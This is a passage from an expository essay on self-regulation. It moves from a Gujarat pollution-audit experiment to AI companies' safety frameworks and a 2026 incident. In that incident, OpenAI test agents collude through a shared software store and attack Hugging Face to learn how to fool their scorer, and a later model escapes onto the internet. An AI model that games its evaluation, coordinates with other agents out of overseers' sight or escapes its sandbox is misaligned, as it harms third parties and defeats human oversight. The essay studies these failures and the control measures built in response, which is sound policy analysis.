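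Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than the estimated cost of doing one properly at most plants, so some auditors had probably never taken the readings. The regulator barely looked at the reports because it didn't believe them. The system had a written rule, a documented procedure and nominally independent auditors, but these did not make the reports reliable, much as decoupling would predict.

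The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, chance put 233 of them into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
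- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those repeat visits.

The researchers also sent the agency to a random sample of plants in the old system to see what honest readings would have been.

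Under the old system, the auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) below the agency's, and suspiciously many reports fell just below the legal limit. In 29 percent of cases, the auditor reported a reading within the limit when the agency found one above it. Under the new system, auditors reported higher readings, which closed between half and 70 percent of the gap. False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6 percent.

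Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Shannon made a similar objection about doctors, but he had honest people in mind, and some of the Gujarat auditors were plainly dishonest when the plant paid them.

About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

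Deterrence explains this well. The legal penalties for plants had not changed, so in Becker's terms F stayed the same and p, the chance of detection, rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants cut pollution the most. The auditors also faced a higher chance of detection. If the agency repeats each reading with a probability of 20 percent, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89 percent chance that it will repeat at least one. Another possible explanation is that accurate readings told some managers about problems they hadn't known they had. The dirtiest plants would then have had the most to learn about their problems as well as the most to fear from penalties, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

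The study by Duflo and colleagues also does not show that changing who paid the auditors was what mattered. They introduced the four parts as one package and say that they cannot separate their effects experimentally. The higher fee may have helped simply because auditors could now afford to do the work. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy in the second year improved reports further. The study also does not show that independent payment is enough, since the auditors knew that somebody might repeat their measurements.

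The closest parallel in medical research is probably the commercial review board, which sponsors can choose and pay. A reform on the Gujarat model would assign each study to a board at random, pay the board from a common fund and have outsiders recheck a sample of its work. But the experiment applies less directly to boards than to auditors, because a board judges a plan in advance, and two careful, honest boards may disagree about the same plan. An auditor measures something that has already happened, so another person with the same equipment can repeat the measurement.

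The Gujarat method is easier to apply to what happens after approval. An outsider could interview a random sample of Hale's patients within a few days. Some would be reluctant to criticise their doctor, but these interviews would probably have found the women in Gray's study who had signed a form without knowing they were research subjects.

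## What AI companies did after publishing safety frameworks

In Gujarat, a second inspector could visit the same plant and repeat the reading. Outsiders can rarely repeat an AI company's tests of its newest systems, because the company owns the model, runs the tests and decides what to publish. Researchers who ask whether AI companies keep their safety promises have therefore worked mostly from the companies' own documents. Better evidence came in 2026, when some promises became expensive to keep. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also let outsiders read some of its internal records after one serious failure.

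### From the White House to company frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI to help with problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

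Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments or report publicly on how companies carried them out. The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, such as GPT-4. Read literally, it would not have applied to a model about as good as GPT-4 that a company released a month later. The September version closed part of this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

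At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. An industry association cited by Wang and colleagues describes safety frameworks as the core of these commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. These frameworks go further than the White House list because they add at least part of a documented procedure to the written principles.

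### How one framework works

OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework. In 2026 the company applied it to a new model called Astra, roughly as follows.

1. OpenAI names a danger and sets a threshold. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines it, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
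2. OpenAI tests the model. It first thought that Astra might reach the Critical level. After more evaluations it announced on 1 September that Astra did, the first of its models to do so.
3. Reaching the level requires stronger safeguards. One of them was closer monitoring of the model, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts its cost at about 20 percent in extra computing.
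4. A safety review decides whether the model may move from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Under the process OpenAI describes, no step requires an outsider's agreement. The board committee has some distance because it doesn't run the tests, but OpenAI's use of "may" leaves it unclear whether the committee looks at any particular decision. The Clinical Center's 1953 rules had a similar weakness, since the central committee saw a plan only if somebody inside the institution referred it.

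OpenAI also sets the thresholds. In August 2026, it was rewriting the framework while its staff were still assessing Astra. That may have been a sensible response to a danger that the old version handled badly, and the new rules may turn out stricter. But an AI company can rewrite its rules during a review, which a hospital reviewing a trial under federal regulations cannot do.

### Scores for keeping promises

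Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. Two team members answered the 480 questions separately. They agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024, so leaks and news reports did not count.

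The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Anthropic second with 80. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied even more between promises:

| Promise | Companies with enough published evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use the model for | 15 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
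| Cover all the listed dangers when red-teaming | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which it would presumably have done anyway in order to sell them. Companies published much less about work that customers never see. On protecting model weights the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also print a figure of 23 percent, but their counts rule it out. If 11 companies scored zero and nobody scored above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21.)

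Some high scores mean little. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, but half of the 16 make no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child exploitation there.

The study mostly measures disclosure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A company that strictly controls access to its weights but says nothing about it would score zero, while one that publishes a good security policy its engineers ignore would score well. A company may have good reason to say nothing, because a detailed description of its security would help someone trying to steal the weights.

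The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did, because nobody scored the companies in 2022, before they signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies making such promises in future report after six months on what they have done, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the promises made a difference.

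In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the text of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent.

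| Part of the framework | Median company | A company copying every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards against known dangers | 21% | 54% |
| How the company looks for dangers | 16% | 47% |
| How it measures risk and how much it will accept | 17% | 39% |

Low marks are not surprising when a young field is held to the standards of nuclear power. The shortfall in the second column is harder to excuse, because at least one company had already promised each of those things. The gap was widest for decisions and checks, where companies could copy ordinary corporate practice without any new science. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors.

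The frameworks were also vague about the steps companies would find hardest to take, such as pausing development. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" such steps or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say. Katz criticized short medical codes for the same vagueness in 1969, though those codes were vague partly because they had to cover every kind of research. An AI company writes only for itself and could choose to be specific.

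Anthropic's 34 percent reflects whether its promises are definite enough for others to check later, not how many it kept. A company could keep a vague promise or break a precise one without changing its grade, which Stelling and colleagues list among their study's limitations.

### What outsiders could check after the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, and the other was an unreleased research model. The company ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task independently. Each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate from each other.

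Many of the exercises were impossible, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents left each other messages in a shared store of software. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had already paused a number of tests once, after agents gained administrator control of the software store on 26 June and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. The company also opened a security investigation and replaced the store with a clean copy. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were passing messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes early warnings. OpenAI had a procedure for pausing and restarting tests,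 but the people who made the decision worked for the company that wanted the results. They may have sincerely thought the clean copy solved the problem, just as Shannon's doctors were sincere when they judged their own plans.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached its data. An internal alert on the 19th led OpenAI's staff to discover on the 20th that its own agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had therefore found the attack before OpenAI did. Testing for dangerous abilities is the second step of the framework, and here the testing itself caused the harm, before OpenAI had any release to decide about.

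When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part, on 21 July, it promised a review with outside advisers under the board's Safety and Security Committee. Three accounts followed. Hugging Face published its own on 29 July, with code and evidence from its systems. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a 91-page one with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher had written it after six days at OpenAI's offices. They could check some things and not others:

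| Question | Could METR and Redwood check it? |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do and write from 7 to 13 July? | Mostly, from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Why did they join the attack? | Yes, from the agents' written reasoning, though AI tools did most of the reading |
| How would the main model behave in new tests? | No, because OpenAI had deactivated it |
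| How did the behaviour arise in training? | No, out of scope |
| Why did the safeguards fail, and would the fixes work? | No, out of scope |
| Was OpenAI's own report accurate? | No, out of scope, and they did not see it before publication |

OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators said in a draft that this was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set. They then drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board, but many of the transcripts had gaps, so they put the share of the activity they held at a bit over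 90 percent. The random check resembles the repeat visits in Gujarat because the investigators chose the sample. But every record still came from OpenAI, and they couldn't search its systems themselves.

OpenAI also kept some control over what the public would read. It set the dates the investigators could study and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report noting it, and they wrote that it had not. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but they admitted that they had weighed the risk of discouraging other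 companies from inviting outsiders in, a pressure on any reviewer who needs an invitation, and that this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction.

The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, which often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the attackers had run on the same model. The investigators caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

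Even so, the investigators' findings changed the public account of the attack. News reports had described the agents as stealing exam answers. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents reasoned that the scorer might read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer did neither.

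OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covered a longer period, including the weeks before and the days after. According to the report, CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate key findings, and the METR and Redwood work informed OpenAI's own analysis. Forlini notes that OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." But she found no copy of the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, and the blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the report for including almost none of the models' own reasoning. The report therefore shows that OpenAI's monitoring failed, but reveals much less about what the agents were trying to do.

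The investigation was independent in that the investigators did not run the tests, but it was neither binding nor complete. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation would involve looking for causes in the model's training and checking whether the planned fixes would address them, which could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

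### Pauses and a shelved release

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety work. This is the best evidence so far that an AI company will give something up for safety. An incident plainly prompted the pause, since OpenAI had published its framework long before July and paused about a month after it discovered the attack.

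The second pause is slightly better evidence for written procedures. On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot and that another model assigned to monitor it caught this. In July OpenAI had learned of an earlier problem only after Hugging Face announced it, so its detection seems to have improved. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed government websites. Both the September incident and the probing may have contributed to the pause.

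The length of the second pause depends on the start date used. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives 11 days, which matches the time from 20 September to 1 October, when training resumed with the models cut off from the internet. The pause lasted six days if counted from 25 September, when OpenAI announced the wider suspension. The suspension covered training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, but not sales. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) points out that OpenAI released a new model, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity, four days after the announcement.

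Some of the changes after the pauses look more durable than the pauses. Each research task at OpenAI now needs permission from a central system called Control Room before the model may produce any output, and staff can stop a task within 35 seconds. Any task in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety justification. If Control Room breaks down, requests to the models stop until someone repairs it. At the time of The Insider's account, this shutdown rule applied to frontier research, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest. The PHS had wanted something similar when it asked for a certificate for each study, but its clerks could check only that the certificate existed. A weakness of OpenAI's system is that its own staff presumably approve the safety justifications.

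On 28 September OpenAI published early guidelines for these justifications. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before certain frontier training runs continue, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Airlines and nuclear plants already use them. Three days after publishing the guidelines, OpenAI resumed training while it was still working on the framework that would make them rules.

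OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In the September article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI later confirmed that it had held the model back to get more time to meet its safety standards. This is the strongest piece of evidence that a safety standard constrained a company, because the model was nearly ready to sell and rivals were releasing theirs.

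It is less clear that the published framework stopped the release. The thresholds described above concern what a model can do, while the concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was whether it would respect limits. In its November account, OpenAI lists requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour among the changes it made after the July attack. The attack therefore seems to have led to a new standard, which then stopped the release. Politics may also have contributed. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Releasing a badly behaved model a few weeks later would have been reckless even without a framework.

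The delay was also short. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the earlier version. The new model may well have fixed the problem, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests and might never reach the public. Neither company has committed to a general halt.

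OpenAI rated Astra at the Critical level in September and added safeguards, as its framework required. It is again unclear whether the framework caused the change. Having a named level at least made it awkward to do nothing, but OpenAI's agents had just broken into another firm, so the company already had strong reason to tighten its controls on hacking.

### Promises that companies changed or met late

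Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework in December 2025. In February 2026 it rewrote the framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Competition is the best explanation for this revision, since the exception is written in terms of competitors. The old pledge would have hurt Anthropic most when a rival was close behind, and the revised one no longer applies in that case. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues warned that companies which measure risk against their competitors could lower their standards together. They also found that some commitments in other revisions seemed to weaken without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes,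 outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

The rewriting also makes compliance hard to measure. A doctor could break the PHS rule but not change it, whereas a company that writes its own rule can replace a demanding promise with an easier one and keep a perfect compliance record. In the deterrence formula, there is then no breach to detect, and the only penalty is criticism when the rule changes.

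Nine months later Anthropic did slow down. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and costly first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller research runs continued.

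If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic stopped expensive work without a scandal or rule forcing it to, which is rare and suggests that the motives behind a pledge can outlast the pledge. Other explanations are possible. He announced the delay in an essay asking for federal legislation, and a company that has just slowed down is more persuasive when it asks the government to slow everyone. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the essay, his first major one since then, so it could more easily afford a delay. And outsiders can't tell whether pre-training would really have begun in November. Amodei does not seem to trust voluntary restraint very far, since he wrote that only law could ensure widespread compliance.

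Companies have a poorer record of telling the public about problems. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed further escapes by AI agents weeks or months after they happened, and some only after independent researchers had found them. The White House commitments asked for reports and information sharing but didn't say how soon, so it is hard to say the companies missed a deadline. On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". The July attack and the pressure that followed are the obvious explanation for the change.

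One blogger argues that OpenAI has also fallen short of a promise about outside access. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and training data. The blogger, thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that access based on what each evaluation needs is less than Altman pledged.

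Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, on terms that reflect gains made since August. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These terms are better than those most of the committees in the historical cases had, but Apollo can only publish and has no power to stop a training run.

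OpenAI linked the agreements to an accord that AI companies had signed at the White House, so politics probably had some influence. The agreements were signed on the day California sued the company, but agreements like these take time to negotiate, so the date is more likely a coincidence than a response.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state argues that this misled the public and broke its consumer protection law. The lawsuit could therefore give published promises a consequence that the companies making them did not plan. The state also counts at least 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little beyond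 public information and blog posts. No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI lab had faced the same problem.

The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The accusation amounts to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, in which an organisation's habits in the laboratory differ from its public assurances. OpenAI's admissions about its monitoring support part of the accusation, but carelessness would explain them just as well.

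If the state wins, companies will have a new reason to keep their promises, much as the conference of 1959 expected codes to help injured patients in court. They will also have a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law already allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI company violates its own framework, and a violation is hard to prove when the framework says only what the company "may consider".

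### The record by commitment

| Commitment | Procedure | Outside check | Consequence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Each company chose its own | None built in; Wang and colleagues later scored published evidence | None set | Average score of 53% at the end of 2024, with no earlier figure to compare |
| Safety frameworks, 2024 onward | The company's own thresholds, tests and safeguards | Stelling and colleagues graded the text | Criticism; possible fines in California | Twelve companies published one; the median grade was 18%, and some promises later weakened |
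| Stronger safeguards at OpenAI's Critical level | Internal tests and safety review | None required | No outside penalty | OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026 and added safeguards |
| Control over models during testing | Isolation, monitoring, approval to restart | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; METR and Redwood investigated by invitation | A pause in August and a lawsuit in November | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face; a smaller escape in September led to a second pause |
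| Evidence of good behaviour before release | Internal tests and safety review | None required | OpenAI held the release back | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic judged its own safeguards | None that could enforce it | Criticism | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, then chose to delay pre-training in November |
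| Employee-level access for outside evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements with four organisations | The evaluators' own reports, with some redactions | Criticism | Access began in November 2026, on narrower terms than Altman had pledged, in thezvi's view |

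## How far human-subject review is a guide for AI safety frameworks

In December 2023, five months after seven AI companies made their commitments to the White House, Laura Stark of Vanderbilt University compared the companies with Beecher. She argued that American scientists and officials had disagreed less about the content of rules for research on people than about whether the government or the profession should enforce them. Beecher wanted scientists to keep the power to judge their own work. Stark saw a similar bid for control in the companies' promises and in some AI leaders' wish to set the terms of any law. Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, had already called such promises a "handshake agreement" because they came with no penalties and no watchdog. Griffin was a policy executive at Mozilla, which had not made the commitments.

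The parallel with human-subject research is good on enforcement but weaker on written rules. Beecher distrusted detailed rules, whereas AI companies write long ones. He also feared that a legal duty to obtain consent would cripple research, while the companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 agreed that it "may make sense to codify" their promises in law. But a company that writes its own rules and decides whether it has followed them still has most of the power that Beecher wanted scientists to keep.

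Stark also described how slowly rules change once they are law. The American government did not substantially update its 1970s rules on human subjects until 2017, after six years of drafts and public comment. An AI company can rewrite its framework in weeks, which helps when a new danger appears but also lets the company drop a promise that has become awkward.

### Money and permission

The strongest effect in the human-subject record came from the 1966 rule, which spread review committees quickly because the Public Health Service (PHS) could withhold grants. Nobody has that kind of power over the largest AI companies, which pay for their research out of sales and investors' money. A government can refuse to buy from a company, but it is only one customer among many. This difference considerably weakens human-subject review as a guide for AI safety frameworks. A safety framework has the same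 form as the written assurance that institutions gave the PHS, but there is no funder to notice if it is missing or inadequate.

Drug companies also pay for their own research, but American law bars them from selling a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Critics cited in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compared self-regulation in AI to letting drug companies sell medicines without that approval. Requiring approval before sale would be the closest substitute for putting conditions on a grant, but it would come too late for some of the dangers. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing. Drug law covers trials as well as sales, and an AI law would similarly have to cover testing before release.

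### What a committee would review, and for whom

Hale can describe her ulcer study in a few pages, and a committee can read them before any patient takes the drug. A company cannot describe a new AI model that way, because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until training is well under way. By the time the model is finished, the company's staff may have been using it for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support it. The paper also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every use.

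Review boards are best at approving work before it starts, but a single approval at that stage would miss much of what matters in AI. It would also have missed the arrival of penicillin during the Tuskegee study. The need for continuing review therefore carries over well to AI, although medical committees mostly carried out such review badly.

Staffing is less of an obstacle to reviewing AI companies than it was for hospitals. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so thorough reviews would not need thousands of reviewers. Reviewing one company properly does take far longer than reviewing one research proposal. The average committee in the 1970s survey spent about 18 hours on each proposal, while METR spent about 11 weeks studying a single question at Anthropic, whether AI was speeding up the company's own research.

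A harder problem is that medical review protects people the investigator can name. Hale knows her twenty patients and can ask each of them. Nobody asked Hugging Face whether it would accept the risk of an OpenAI test, and a company could hardly get consent from everyone a stolen or misbehaving model might harm. Consent forms, which took up most of the committees' effort, therefore have no close counterpart in AI testing. Copying the American rules closely would also leave out the main danger, because under those rules boards should not weigh the long-range effects of applying the results.

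Stark noted that the regulations of the 1970s covered living subjects but largely left out people whose genetic material or data researchers used. The Havasupai, an Indigenous people in Arizona, later sued Arizona State University for using their genetic material in ways they had not agreed to.

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) recommends basing AI review mainly on the biosafety committees that examine research with altered DNA, and adding features from the committees for human and animal research. Riskier projects would get closer review. Biosafety review seems a better fit than human-subject review, since a dangerous organism, like a dangerous AI model, can harm people who have never heard of the laboratory. But biosafety committees also belong to the institution that does the research, so following this approach doesn't settle whether AI review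 committees would be independent enough.

Without human subjects, AI development also lacks a safeguard that Beecher relied on, which is that a doctor who sees a patient getting worse may stop the experiment out of compassion. An engineer running thousands of AI agents never meets the people the agents might harm, and may not know that those people exist. In this respect, the case for outside review is stronger in AI than in medicine.

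### Colleagues and competitors

An AI company's internal safety group is even less independent than the hospital committees of 1966, because its members work for, and may own shares in, the company that wants to release the model. A professor on a hospital committee could vote against a study without objecting to the hospital's whole business.

Employees may also be afraid to speak to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, staff who believe the two men will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

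Competition weakens voluntary promises more than any other difference between the two cases. The PHS applied its rule to every applicant from the same date, so setting up a committee did not put a hospital at a disadvantage. An AI company that delays a model alone may lose customers to its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-week delay costs a company $1 billion if its rivals carry on and $200 million if they delay as well. A company that values the extra safety at $500 million would accept the delay under a common rule but refuse it otherwise. Shannon's doctors were not careless or dishonest, and managers who refuse the delay need not be either.

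### Codes in the chemical industry

Rivals can try to solve this problem by adopting a code together. The chemical industry did so after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1988 the American industry's trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to follow codes on issues such as pollution, accidents and local residents' concerns. For more than a decade the programme had no outside certification and no serious penalty for members that fell short.

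The best-known test of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, is Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). It compared the toxic emissions that members and non-members had to report to the US government, using data from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996 and allowing for size and type of business. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of work were more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such a programme is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because firms can benefit from its reputation without doing the work.

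A comparison like this can mislead because the dirty firms that joined may have had the factories that were hardest to clean up. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013 using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joined, they used the regulatory pressure on each firm, which affected whether it joined but in their view did not directly affect pollution at a particular plant. Plants owned by members had about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other firms. That is a worse result than King and Lenox's, but it depends on the assumption about regulatory pressure, which nobody can fully check.

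The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Using a similar method, they estimated that membership cut accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or roughly two-thirds. So the programme must have had some real effect.

The most likely explanation for the split is who bears the harm, though neither study tested this. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment, injures its workers and stops production, so managers had reason to use the safety codes, whereas pollution mostly harms neighbours. If this explanation is right, AI companies may keep promises to protect model weights more reliably than promises about dangers to outsiders, because theft of the weights would hurt the companies directly.

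### Peer inspection in nuclear power and aviation

American nuclear power is a more encouraging example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are confidential, but chief executives see how their rivals did, and the industry's insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. By the industry's own count, the typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s.

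The improvement is large, but it is unclear how much of it came from the Institute's inspections, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and no group of reactors went without inspection for comparison. Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that the inspectors needed the regulator to get results. The Institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The Institute then pressed the owner's board much harder, and the company's leaders left.

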